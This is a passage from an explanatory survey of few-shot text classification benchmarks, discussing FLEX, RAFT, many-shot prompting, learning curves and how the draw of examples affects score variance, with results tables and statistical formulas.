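| Zero-shot, after meta-training | 75.6 | 87.6 | 41.1 | 71.0 |
| Few-shot, after meta-training | 80.2 | 86.8 | 62.4 | 77.9 |

(The transfer columns group the datasets. In the rows without meta-training, the model had no practice on related tasks.)

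A few examples from the new task raised the overall score by 12.8 points without meta-training (training on other tasks) and by 6.9 points after it. Meta-training without examples scored slightly higher (71.0) than examples without meta-training (69.3). On the domain-transfer datasets, the meta-trained model scored a little lower with examples than without them. It could already do these tasks, and fine-tuning on a handful of examples may have disrupted what it had learned.

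Bragg and colleagues meta-trained UniFew only on episodes with five classes and five examples per class. Given what Cao and colleagues found, varying these numbers during meta-training might have raised UniFew's scores, but the FLEX experiments did not test this.

### Is one to five per class realistic?

Bragg and colleagues say they stopped at five examples per class because language models already did well with few examples or none, and because earlier work had used one or five. They stopped at ten classes partly so that the examples would fit in the prompt for methods that put them there. These reasons are sensible for a research benchmark, but none of them comes from observing how many examples users have.

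For a two-class task, FLEX provides two to ten examples, with an average of six. Most people could label six film reviews in a few minutes, and anyone who wanted a good classifier would probably label more, perhaps as many as the 50 that RAFT provides. The average of 30 examples for a ten-class task is more plausible. FLEX's range also suits tasks in which an expert needs an hour to label each example.

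The imbalance is also mild, since every class has at least one example and none has more than five times as many as another. In a task where 5 per cent of documents belong to the rarer class, a random sample would typically have a ratio of 19 to 1. Finally, developers who read FLEX's rules know that each class will have between one and five examples, so they can still fit a method to that range.

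The range affects what a researcher would conclude from UniFew. Bragg and colleagues also ran it with 16 training examples per class, plus 16 more for deciding when to stop training, on five of the datasets that FLEX uses. The two sets of accuracies can be put side by side:

| Dataset | 1–5 per class, no meta-training | 1–5 per class, meta-trained | 16 per class, no meta-training | 16 per class, meta-trained |
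|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR (product reviews) | 90.1 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 92.7 |
| MR (film reviews) | 78.6 | 89.4 | 87.2 | 90.2 |
| SNLI (inference) | 55.8 | 80.9 | 75.6 | 84.9 |
| Subj (fact or opinion) | 60.5 | 68.7 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| TREC (question types) | 58.1 | 60.0 | 86.7 | 86.1 |
| Average | 68.6 | 78.4 | 85.3 | 88.3 |

Meta-training adds 9.8 points on average with one to five examples per class. With 16, it adds only 3.0, and it does not help on TREC. The comparison is approximate because the test examples differed and UniFew trained for longer in the 16-example runs, but the drop is large and the benefit shrinks on all five datasets. A team that used only FLEX would therefore have reason to recommend meta-training more strongly than a team that used only 16 examples per class.

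On SNLI, UniFew without meta-training gained little from one to five examples per class but much more from 16. It scored 52.6 on FLEX's zero-shot episodes, 55.8 with one to five examples per class, and 75.6 with 16.

### Do rankings change when examples go in the prompt?

UniFew learns by fine-tuning. Most people now put examples in a prompt, and two studies from 2026 suggest that the number matters there as well. In the news-sorting test by Dwivedi and Soni, the ranking of the five models changed with the total number of examples. The table gives macro F1, multiplied by 100:

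| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranks first with no examples and last with two. Llama 3.1 8B ranks last with no examples, second with one, and last again with eight.

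With only 200 test articles, Gemini's improvement with two examples and GPT-4o-mini's with eight could be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval around Gemini's zero-shot score runs from 84.2 to 92.5, and Dwivedi and Soni estimate that they would need at least 700 articles to detect a four-point gain reliably. The changes in the Llama models' scores are far too large to be explained by the choice of test articles. But the intervals don't account for the choice of examples, and Llama 4 Scout's rises and falls seem to depend more on which examples it was given than on how many.

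Dwivedi and Soni attribute Llama 3.3's partial recovery at five and eight examples to a return to the short answer format. The model might instead have recovered because those prompts, unlike the shorter ones, had enough examples to cover all four categories.

The way Dwivedi and Soni extracted categories from the answers is also a problem. When Llama 3.3 was given five examples, their first program failed to find a category in 76 per cent of its answers, and the model scored 25.6. A corrected program raised the score to 78.5. They blame long answers that gave the category within a sentence, but the code they print for the first program searches the whole answer and should have found the category in the example they give. That example is also longer than the 20-token limit they set for answers. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the Llama 3.3 scores are weak evidence about the effect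 of examples.

Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, avoided the parsing problem by choosing the allowed label to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the model never had to write a readable answer. They tested five small open models on three natural language inference datasets, using ten draws and up to 15 examples in total.

Phi-4-Mini gave the clearest result. On MNLI, which has three classes, it scored 50.8 with no examples and did very badly with up to five. With a single example, it put nearly everything in one class. With 15 examples it scored 80.6, close to the best model, Gemma 2, at 80.9, and well above Mistral's best score with any number of examples, 71.8. A benchmark would therefore have ranked Phi-4-Mini near the bottom if it used three examples and near the top if it used 15. The effect depended on both the model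 and the task. Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 hardly changed on MNLI as examples were added, and Phi-4-Mini's score did not collapse on QNLI, which has two classes.

Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the best number of examples ranged from 1 to 15. Dikaios and colleagues report that examples beat the zero-shot prompt in every combination, 13 times by a statistically significant margin. That comparison favours examples, because they picked the best of eight few-shot settings after seeing the scores and compared it with a single zero-shot result. Some of the eight settings differed only in the label of a single example, and the choice of label also affected the scores. Llama 3.1 did best on all three datasets with one example in which the second sentence followed from the first.

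The studies show that the ranking of models can change with the number of examples. Neither study tested any of the strongest models of late 2026, which generally need demonstrations less.

### Hundreds or thousands of examples

GPT-3's 2,048-token limit left room for only about 32 examples. Many current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, and researchers now test many-shot prompting, which puts hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt.

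Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, used Banking77, in which the system sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types. They gave Llama 3.1 8B between 1 and 70 examples per class. At 70 per class, the prompt holds 5,390 examples and fills the model's limit of 128,000 tokens. They report that accuracy levelled off at 50 to 70 examples per class, but with randomly chosen examples it still rose from 80.8 per cent at 50 to 82.3 per cent at 70. Shuffling the examples changed scores by two or three points, which is more than this rise, so it is unclear whether accuracy had levelled off or would have kept rising with more examples.

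Picking the examples most similar to each question worked best in short prompts, but random examples worked better in long ones. When Upasani and colleagues chose similar examples separately for each class, accuracy fell from 83.4 per cent with one example per class to 67.4 per cent with 70. Their best result overall came from 77 similar examples chosen without balancing the classes. As in most of GPT-3's SuperGLUE tests, each question had its own set of examples, so this result required more than 77 labelled examples in total.

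How much examples help also depends on the task. These are scores for the larger Llama 3.3 70B with different total numbers of examples:

| Task | 0 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (extracting information) | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 48.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
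| English–German translation | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the first four examples. The jump on ARC-Challenge is probably due to the answer format, since four examples can hardly teach a model that much science. On tasks like these, scores would be nearly the same with 32 examples as with four, but on a classification task with 77 classes they would differ more.

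Other recent work also finds that adding examples can stop helping well before the prompt is full. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), translation into languages with little training data stopped improving at roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples, although the prompt could hold a million. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that scores eventually fell even when every added example was correct and closely matched to the task, which suggests that length itself is a cause. By contrast, *AdapShot* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which accuracy on tasks with many classes kept rising with more examples. It also describes a possible reason for the mixed results: models can handle 64,000 tokens when they only need to find similar examples, but some get worse at 16,000 when they have to combine information from all of them.

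### Crossing curves

A learning curve plots a method's score against the number of training examples. Two curves cross when one method learns quickly and then stalls while another starts badly and keeps improving. Suppose that methods A and B have these accuracies with $n$ examples per class:

$$A(n) = 85 - \frac{20}{n}, \qquad B(n) = 95 - \frac{60}{n}$$

A leads B by 65 to 35 with one example per class. They tie at 80 with four examples, and B leads by about 91 to 84 with 16. Two benchmarks that use one and 16 examples per class would therefore rank A and B in opposite orders, and both rankings would be correct for the number of examples used.

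Averaging over several sizes does not remove the problem. If $n$ is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, A averages 75.9 and B 67.6, even though B is already ahead at five. FLEX's overall score is this kind of average, which avoids rewarding methods that work at only one size but still favours methods that are good with very few examples.

The learning curves of real methods sometimes cross. Triantafillou and colleagues found that prototypical networks and a related method led with very few images per class but levelled off early, while ordinary fine-tuning and some other methods improved faster as images were added. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the wider machine learning literature, cites a comparison in which curves crossed in 15 of 36 cases, but also cites work suggesting that they do not cross.

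Testing only two example counts and guessing the results for others is risky. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) found that about 14 per cent of the learning curves in *LCDB 1.1*, a large database, departed significantly from the expected shape, in which scores rise steadily with ever smaller gains. Phi-4-Mini's results on MNLI would also have misled anyone who stopped at five examples.

### What a whole curve costs

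Triantafillou and colleagues recommend publishing plots of performance against the number of examples and classes alongside the average. A benchmark whose episodes vary in the number of examples already contains some of the data for these plots. For example, 90 episodes of a two-class FLEX dataset include 180 cases of a class with one to five examples, about 36 for each number. A researcher could plot how well a method recognises a class against the number of examples given for that class, without running anything new.

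Such a plot needs care because a class with five examples has an advantage over a class with only one. The number of classes can also hide the effect of the number of examples. In *Meta-Album* (2023), an image benchmark that varies both, accuracy had a correlation of −0.55 with the number of classes and only 0.1 with the number of examples per class.

Running separate tests at each size gives a cleaner curve, but the training time for fine-tuning grows roughly in proportion to the number of sizes. Bragg and colleagues took about 95 seconds to train UniFew for 300 steps on one episode. At that rate, 90 episodes on each of the 12 datasets would take nearly 30 hours on one graphics card, and repeating this for five sizes would take more than 140 hours.

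Prompting takes less compute if the number of examples doubles each time. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, tests 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples in total. It uses ten fixed sets of examples at each size above zero and reports the mean and standard deviation. One pass through all the sizes uses 63 examples per test question, about twice as many as the largest size.

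The same design would be practical for short texts. Khatri, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) report in *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning* that TREC examples average about 20 tokens, so the curve would need around 1,300 tokens of examples per question. With TREC's 500 test questions and ten draws, that is about 6.5 million tokens. By comparison, 500 questions with Upasani and colleagues' longest prompt would take 64 million tokens for one draw at one size. A model can process the examples once and store the results for later questions, but Khatri and colleagues note that the stored results use a lot of memory and that the model still has to read them for every new question.

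A curve also gives researchers more scores to choose from. If each group reports only its method's best score, a method with an erratic curve gains an unfair advantage, because the best of seven noisy scores is usually too high. The benchmark's designer can prevent this by announcing in advance which sizes, or which average over them, will decide the ranking.

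## Naturally occurring tasks under deployment rules: the RAFT benchmark

Alex and colleagues released RAFT (Real-world Annotated Few-shot Tasks) in 2021. FLEX and the GLUE-derived benchmarks borrow their tasks from language research, while RAFT's are based on work that people would otherwise give to a research assistant, such as screening papers for a literature review. Several of RAFT's creators worked at Ought, the non-profit behind Elicit, a research tool that could classify texts.

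"RAFT: A Real-World Few-Shot Text Classification Benchmark" argues that a benchmark should copy both the tasks people want done and the conditions under which they would do them. SuperGLUE and FewGLUE contain mostly short texts, so a good score on them is little evidence of how well a system handles long documents. Unrealistic conditions can make a score too low, for example if the test forbids looking things up or names the classes "0" and "1" instead of "about literature" and "about movies". They can also make it too high, for example if developers choose their settings using far more labelled examples than a user would have.

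RAFT covers only classification. Software can score labels more reliably than free-form text, and a lot of useful work consists of sorting texts into classes.

### Choosing the tasks

Alex and colleagues had four criteria:

- The data occur naturally. Nobody produced them to test or improve a language model.
- The correct labels are worth something to somebody, who would gladly hand the task to assistants or crowdworkers if that were fast and cheap enough.
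- The classes keep realistic proportions, even if one of them is very rare.
- The answers are not a simple web search away. The designers rejected LIAR, a set of political statements with truth ratings from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, because a search of that site would have given a perfect score.

They found datasets through an open call, through users of Elicit and by searching two online collections. They settled on 11:

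| Task | What the system decides | Classes | Test examples | Long inputs | Needs expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE Corpus V2 | Whether a sentence from a medical case report concerns a drug's harmful side effect | 2 | 5,000 | No | Yes |
| Banking77 | What a bank customer is asking about | 77 | 5,000 | No | No |
| NeurIPS impact statement risks | Whether an AI paper's impact statement mentions a harmful use of the research | 2 | 150 | Yes | No |
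| OneStopEnglish | Whether a news article is at elementary, intermediate or advanced level for learners of English | 3 | 516 | Yes | No |
| Overruling | Whether a sentence in a legal text overturns an earlier decision | 2 | 2,350 | No | Yes |
| Semiconductor org types | Whether an organisation is a university, a company or a research institute | 3 | 449 | No | No |
| Systematic Review Inclusion | Whether a paper passes screening for a review on charitable giving | 2 | 2,243 | Yes | No |
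| TAI safety research | Whether a work is research on the safety of transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) | 2 | 1,639 | Yes | Yes |
| Terms of Service | Whether a clause may be unfair to consumers | 2 | 5,000 | No | Yes |
| TweetEval Hate | Whether a tweet contains hate speech against immigrants or women | 2 | 2,966 | No | No |
| Twitter complaints | Whether a tweet contains a complaint | 2 | 3,399 | No | No |

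"Naturally occurring" describes RAFT's texts better than its tasks. According to Ought's *Dataset Card for RAFT*, the benchmark was meant to use tasks that nobody had assembled for testing language models. Only three datasets came from people who had used Elicit for their own projects: the impact statements, the semiconductor organisations and the AI safety papers. Most of the others already existed as research datasets, and some of those had been built with language software in mind. The medical corpus is called a "benchmark corpus" in the title of its original paper, and the hate-speech tweets come from a 2019 competition for detection systems. People do need to find drug side effects and hateful tweets, but nobody necessarily needed these particular labels for that work.

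The semiconductor task also differs from the original job. Its creators wanted to know how much universities and companies had each contributed to chip research. They deleted every organisation whose name contained "universit", because any language model would classify those correctly, but kept abbreviations such as "Univ." This makes the test better at separating models, but it removes easy cases that a user would have and changes the proportions of the classes. A system would probably score higher on the full list than on the RAFT version.

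### Fifty labelled examples, drawn at random

Each task comes with 50 labelled examples in total, not per class. Alex and colleagues chose the number from their experience with users of Elicit, who were willing to label about that many for a task with a few thousand unlabelled texts. They published no figures on this, so 50 is an informed estimate. It suits some tasks less well than others. The impact-statement dataset has only 200 statements, and someone who had labelled 50 of them might well label the other 150 by hand.

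RAFT has no development set, because a user who has labelled 50 examples has no other labelled data. Releasing so few labels also makes it harder for entrants to tune on extra ones.

The designers drew the examples at random, without adjusting for the overall class proportions, to match the situation of a user with many unlabelled texts. This matters a great deal for two of RAFT's tasks, though it makes little difference for a task with two common classes.

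**Banking77.** With 77 classes and 50 examples, at least 27 classes have no example. The number would be exactly 27 only if all 50 examples belonged to different classes, which is very unlikely. If the classes were equally common, the expected number without an example would be

$$77 \times \left(\frac{76}{77}\right)^{50} \approx 40$$

A system that learned only from the examples could never give those 40 answers. Each of those classes would have an F1 of 0, so the system's macro F1 could not exceed 37/77, or 0.48, even if it recognised every query from the 37 classes in the examples. It would also have to assign the remaining queries to those 37 classes, and spreading them evenly would lower this maximum to about 0.31.

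More than half of Banking77 is therefore effectively a zero-shot test, in which systems have to rely on the class names instead of examples. A system can infer from the name "card_swallowed", for instance, that the class covers a query about a card stuck in a cash machine. A balanced sample would need at least 77 examples, and someone labelling queries at random would have to label about 380 on average before every class had appeared once.

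In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Schick and Schütze (2021) ran their method PET on RAFT, and their models gave the same answer for every unlabelled paper in the Systematic Review Inclusion task. They checked the 50 training examples and found that 49 were labelled "not included".

This draw was typical. Always answering "not included" scores a macro F1 of 0.493 on the test set, which implies that about 2.8 per cent of the papers, or roughly 62 of 2,243, belong in the review. At that rate, a random draw of 50 has a 25 per cent chance of containing no such paper and a 35 per cent chance of containing exactly one. Most users who labelled 50 papers at random would therefore find one such paper or none.

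A single positive example gives almost no basis for tuning a classifier. Alex and colleagues tried 14 settings of AdaBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and checked each on the training examples. On this task all 14 scored 0.495, the same as labelling every paper "not included" when 49 of the 50 have that label.

A balanced set of 25 papers from each class would solve this, but someone would have to label about 900 randomly chosen papers, roughly 40 per cent of the collection, to find 25 that belong in the review. By then the user would have done much of the screening by hand, so a benchmark that supplied the balanced set would test a situation that hardly ever arises.

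Random sampling can be too pessimistic, though. Researchers starting a review usually know a few papers that belong in it, and they can search the unlabeled papers for phrases such as "systematic review". Either would give them more positive examples than RAFT provides. Adding a few deliberately chosen examples of the rare class to a random sample might be closer to what a sensible user would do, but the sample's class proportions would no longer show how common each class is.

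### Instructions and class names

Instructions can partly replace labelled examples, so RAFT supplies the instructions that human labellers received. Alex and colleagues wrote them from published descriptions of the datasets or with help from the datasets' creators. The banking instructions are two sentences long, while those for Terms of Service give rules for eight kinds of clause. For instance, labellers had to mark any clause that lets the provider change the terms unilaterally as potentially unfair, a rule that can be applied without seeing an example.

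Other instructions leave more to judgement. A paper counts as research on the safety of transformative AI only if its authors would probably not have written it without that concern, and the instructions describe judging motivation as subjective. Fifty examples can help show how the dataset's creators applied this criterion.

Every class also has a meaningful name. If a dataset only numbered its classes, the designers named them based on their own understanding of the task.

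### Unlabelled texts, web searches and hidden answers

RAFT lets entrants train on the test examples themselves, without their labels. This would be cheating in many machine learning tests, but it is realistic for a user who wants 2,000 abstracts sorted and already has all of them. The rule is less realistic for Banking77, because a bank wants to sort queries that customers haven't sent yet. It would have plenty of old queries to train on, but not the ones it needed to classify.

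Systems may also search the web, as a research assistant could. Ideally, they would see only information from before the labels were needed. A published review normally lists the papers it covers, for example, so searching today could reveal answers that were unavailable during screening. Alex and colleagues wanted such a time limit but had no practical way to impose one.

Since teams upload only their predicted labels, they can combine several systems or use a commercial model whose weights are secret. RAFT keeps its test labels private, but for nine of the 11 tasks the labels also exist elsewhere on the internet, and the designers could only discourage people from looking for them.

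The RAFT leaderboard scored one submission a week, every Sunday at noon UTC, according to Ought's *RAFT Submission Template*. Scoring every upload immediately would have let a team try many variants and keep the best, which amounts to using the test set as a development set. A weekly limit slows this down but still permits 52 attempts a year.

The RAFT leaderboard no longer works. A Hugging Face employee, lewtun, posted a notice in *Add maintenance message* that RAFT was not accepting submissions, and by June 2026 the leaderboard showed a runtime error on Ought's Hugging Face page. Because the test labels are private, a team with a new system cannot get an official score.

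RAFT scores each task by macro F1, since some classes are rare, and the overall score is the unweighted average over the 11 tasks. The 150 impact statements therefore count as much as the 5,000 banking queries.

### How the GPT-3 baseline worked

Alex and colleagues tested GPT-3 as a baseline for later entrants. Each prompt contained the instructions, a list of the possible labels, some of the 50 labelled examples and the text to classify. The researchers looked up the 100 words or word pieces with the highest probability of coming next and chose the label whose first piece had the highest probability. Many labels in Banking77 begin with the same piece, so the researchers put a different number in front of each label.

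They chose the settings by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each of the 50 examples from the other 49. This requires no extra labels, but it evaluates each setting on only 50 predictions, and Perez and colleagues had already warned that the method is unreliable with so few examples.

Using the task's own instructions instead of a bare list of labels raised the average F1 from 0.551 to 0.593. More than half of the gain came from Terms of Service, the task with the eight kinds of clause, where F1 rose from 0.438 to 0.691. The bare list did better on two tasks, the medical sentences and the complaints.

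Choosing the training examples most similar to the text being classified, instead of random ones, raised the average F1 from 0.593 to 0.622. The effect again varied widely across tasks. F1 rose by more than 0.2 on OneStopEnglish and on the AI safety papers, but fell on four other tasks, including Systematic Review Inclusion, where it went from 0.495 to 0.419.

Part of the reason may be how the two methods treat rare classes. In Ought's *raft baselines* code (2021), the "random" option first picks one example from each class and then fills the remaining places at random. The similarity option does not guarantee an example from each class. In the sample prompt for Systematic Review Inclusion, all five examples are papers that do not belong in the review, so GPT-3 had only the instructions, and no example, to indicate what a suitable paper looks like.

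GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens created another problem. Only one or two complete OneStopEnglish articles would fit in a prompt, so Alex and colleagues shortened the texts. If the instructions take up $I$ tokens and the separators between examples $S$ tokens, the space left is

$$E = 2048 - I - S$$

The text to classify gets at most $\frac{1}{4}E$, and each of the $N$ training examples at most $\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{E}{N}$. They shortened the text of an example and kept its label whole. They also put the most informative fields first and left out authors' names and web addresses. With instructions of 236 tokens and separators of two tokens each, the rule works out like this:

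| Training examples | Space left | Text to classify | Each training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,800 | 450 | 270 |
| 25 | 1,760 | 440 | 52 |
| 50 | 1,710 | 427 | 25 |

An abstract of 250 words takes up roughly 330 tokens. With five examples, most of each abstract fits. With 50, there is room for little more than the title. (The published code is a little more generous, because it gives the training examples any space that a short target text leaves over.)

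The best number of examples therefore depended on the length of the texts. These are leave-one-out F1 scores, with 49 examples as the maximum because one is always held out:

| Task | 5 | 10 | 25 | 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneStopEnglish (long articles) | 0.528 | 0.456 | 0.445 | 0.394 |
| Overruling (single sentences) | 0.860 | 0.920 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| Twitter complaints (tweets) | 0.688 | 0.733 | 0.862 | 0.842 |
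| Average of all 11 tasks | 0.611 | 0.593 | 0.617 | 0.598 |

The average hardly changes, because gains on short texts offset losses on long ones. Alex and colleagues chose the number of examples separately for each task. For the hate-speech tweets, they used 50 by mistake, although 25 had performed better.

### The scores in 2021

GPT-3 averaged 0.627 on the test sets and crowdworkers 0.735. AdaBoost, which used only counts of words and short phrases, averaged 0.514. Later systems raised the best score, but these were the original results:

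| Task | Crowdworkers | GPT-3 | AdaBoost | Always the most common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE Corpus V2 | 0.830 | 0.686 | 0.543 | 0.446 |
| Banking77 | 0.607 | 0.299 | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| NeurIPS impact statement risks | 0.857 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.353 |
| OneStopEnglish | 0.646 | 0.431 | 0.475 | 0.164 |
| Overruling | 0.917 | 0.937 | 0.838 | 0.337 |
| Semiconductor org types | 0.908 | 0.769 | 0.455 | 0.271 |
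| Systematic Review Inclusion | 0.468 | 0.516 | 0.506 | 0.493 |
| TAI safety research | 0.609 | 0.656 | 0.556 | 0.344 |
| Terms of Service | 0.627 | 0.574 | 0.560 | 0.471 |
| TweetEval Hate | 0.722 | 0.526 | 0.443 | 0.366 |
| Twitter complaints | 0.897 | 0.821 | 0.625 | 0.391 |
| Average | 0.735 | 0.627 | 0.514 | 0.331 |

Crowdworkers beat GPT-3 on eight of the 11 tasks, with the largest gap on Banking77. Alex and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 struggled on tasks with many classes or long texts. Banking77's list of labels also took up much of the prompt, and the sample prompt contains only ten examples.

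AdaBoost scored 0.023 on Banking77, which shows how little a system can do there without understanding the class names. But it beat GPT-3 on OneStopEnglish, perhaps because it could use the full text of every article. It also had a higher average score than two smaller language models, GPT-2 (0.458) and GPT-Neo (0.481). Those models were given as many examples per prompt as GPT-3, which may not have been the best number for them.

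Without any examples, GPT-3 averaged only 0.292, less than a system that always gives the most common answer. Its scores on the medical sentences (0.163) and Systematic Review Inclusion (0.027) match those of a system that always gives the rarer answer, so it probably answered "ADE-related" and "included" nearly every time. On these two tasks, the examples may therefore have helped more by correcting a strong bias toward one label than by teaching GPT-3 what the classes mean.

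### How the crowdworkers were tested

Alex and colleagues hired workers through Surge, a crowdsourcing company, and tried to match what a system would have by giving them the same instructions, class names and 50 labelled examples, and letting them search the web. They told workers to follow the examples if the instructions and examples seemed to conflict.

To qualify, workers labelled at least ten of 20 training examples and could refer to the other 30. Those with at least median accuracy went on to the test, which used 100 random test examples per task. Five people labelled each example, and the most common answer counted, with ties broken at random. Systematic Review Inclusion had no qualifying round because its classes were so uneven, and workers labelled 200 papers instead of 100.

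Such small samples make some of the human scores very uncertain. If Banking77's classes are equally common, about 21 of the 77 would not appear among 100 random queries, and most of the rest would appear only once or twice. Only five or six of the 200 papers for the review would be expected to belong in it. GPT-3's lead of 0.02 on Overruling could easily be due to chance.

The workers also had to be quick. They earned $2,030 in total, and Alex and colleagues conservatively estimate their pay at $15 an hour. That makes at most 135 hours for roughly 6,000 answers, or about 80 seconds each, including time spent reading instructions and looking things up. A careful research assistant would probably take longer over a legal clause or an abstract and might do better.

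GPT-3 was much cheaper than the crowdworkers, and cost is one reason to automate. Running it on all 28,712 test examples cost about $2,600, or nine cents each. The crowdworkers' answers cost about $1.70 per example, because each example needed five people.

### Limits that the designers acknowledged

All of RAFT's tasks are in English, though many organisations work in other languages or in several. The designers found some tasks through their own contacts, who worked disproportionately in technology and policy. Two of the 11 tasks concern papers about AI and a third concerns chip research, while none involves invoices, job applications or school work. RAFT's average score is therefore a poor guide to how well a system would do on office work in general.

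The human baseline comes from crowdworkers without special training. On the four tasks that need expertise, they clearly beat GPT-3 only on the medical sentences. A law firm would have a lawyer identify overruling sentences, so a system that beats the crowdworkers on that task may still not be good enough to replace the lawyer. Alex and colleagues invited others to collect expert baselines.

RAFT's designers acknowledged that a single measure can't suit every use, because some users most need to avoid false alarms and others misses. Suppose that 62 of the 2,243 papers in Systematic Review Inclusion belong in the review. System A selects 200 papers, including all 62. System B selects 40, of which 31 belong. A's macro F1 is 0.72 and B's is 0.80, so B would rank higher on RAFT. But a researcher using A could find every relevant paper by reading 200 abstracts instead of 2,243, while one using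 B would miss half of them.

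## How much the choice of examples changes a comparison

The examples a researcher happens to draw can change a method's score by more than the gap between two competing methods. Whether a benchmark needs five draws or ninety depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from the choice of examples.

### Where the variation comes from

Four sources of chance affect most few-shot scores:

| Source | What changes | How to isolate it |
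|---|---|---|
| Draw | Which labelled examples the method receives | Redraw the examples and keep everything else |
| Order | The sequence of the same examples | Shuffle one draw several times |
| Initialisation | The starting values of any new weights | Retrain on one draw with new seeds |
| Test set | Which texts the method has to classify | Score one finished system on different texts |

There is a fifth when a language model picks its words partly at random, so that the same prompt can produce different answers.

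Most studies change several of these at once, but Bragg and colleagues' results for their baseline, UniFew, allow a rough separation. On film reviews, UniFew's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.5 points across the 90 few-shot episodes and 3.3 across the zero-shot episodes, which have no training examples. Variances (the squares of standard deviations) add up when their sources are independent, so the training examples and the fine-tuning account for about $10.5^2 - 3.3^2 = 99$ of the 110 squared points, or 90 per cent. That share includes the effect of the number of examples, which FLEX also varies. On news headlines, by contrast, where each episode has its own set of categories, the standard deviation was higher without examples (10.1) than with them (7.7).

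Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, varied only the test set. They scored two finished models, without further training, on random subsets of 50 to 500 test items in 16 African languages. The scores varied most with 50 to 100 items and settled at around 300. Theory predicts a similar pattern, with a standard deviation at 60 per cent accuracy of 6.9 points for 50 items, 2.8 for 300 and 2.2 for 500. Tiwari and colleagues also conclude that small subsets make models look better than they are. This is doubtful, because a random subset is as likely to be too hard as too easy, and a few easy subsets could produce the same pattern by chance.

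### Why a larger test set cannot replace more draws

Take a benchmark that uses $E$ draws and tests each on $n$ fresh items. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the method's true accuracy between draws, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer within a draw. The variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{E} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{E\,n}$$

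For a method with accuracy $p$, $\sigma_w^2$ is slightly less than $p(1-p)$. The number of test items appears only in the second term, so a larger test set leaves the first term untouched. If accuracy averages 80 per cent and has a standard deviation of 5 points between draws, the average score has these standard errors (the square root of the variance above):

| Draws | Test items per draw | Answers in total | Standard error, in points |
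|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.8 |

With one draw of examples, using ten times as many test items barely reduces the error, which would be 5 points even with an infinite test set. Dividing the original 500 items among five draws nearly halves the error, with no increase in the number of answers needed. Giving each item its own draw, as OpenAI did for most of GPT-3's SuperGLUE tests, reduces the error further. This takes little extra compute when the examples go in a prompt, but a method that fine-tunes would have to train 500 times.

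The formula assumes each draw has its own test items. LM-BFF's protocol tests all five draws on the same items, so if those items happen to be easy, all five scores are too high and averaging them doesn't remove the error. The error matters little with thousands of test items but a good deal with a few hundred.

FLEX assembles a new test set for every episode. Ninety test sets of average size would hold 42,300 texts, but FLEX has only 835 texts for Reuters and 500 for TREC, so it reuses the same texts many times. The resulting interval shows how much the average would change with another 90 episodes made from these texts, and it understates the uncertainty about new texts of the same kind. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (2024) examines this reuse in image benchmarks and shows that accounting for it changes the width of the intervals. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the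 general rule that researchers should resample whatever they want to generalise over. Repeated answers to one task show only how much a model's performance varies on that task, so researchers need new tasks to find out how it does on others.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Papers put all three of these after a "±" sign, although they answer different questions.

The standard deviation describes how far the result of a single draw typically falls from the average. It is the relevant figure for users, who will have only one set of examples. More draws give a better estimate of it but don't make it smaller.

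The standard error describes how far the average score over $E$ draws is likely to be from the average over all possible draws. It equals $s/\sqrt{E}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, so it shrinks as draws are added.

A 95 per cent confidence interval turns the standard error into a range:

$$\text{mean} \pm t \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{E}}$$

Here $t$ is a multiplier that allows for having estimated $s$ from only a few draws. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true average. With a standard deviation of 5 points, and a test set large enough to ignore, the intervals are:

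| Draws | Standard error | Multiplier $t$ | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 4.30 | ±12.4 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.78 | ±6.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.26 | ±3.6 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 2.09 | ±2.3 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 1.99 | ±1.0 |

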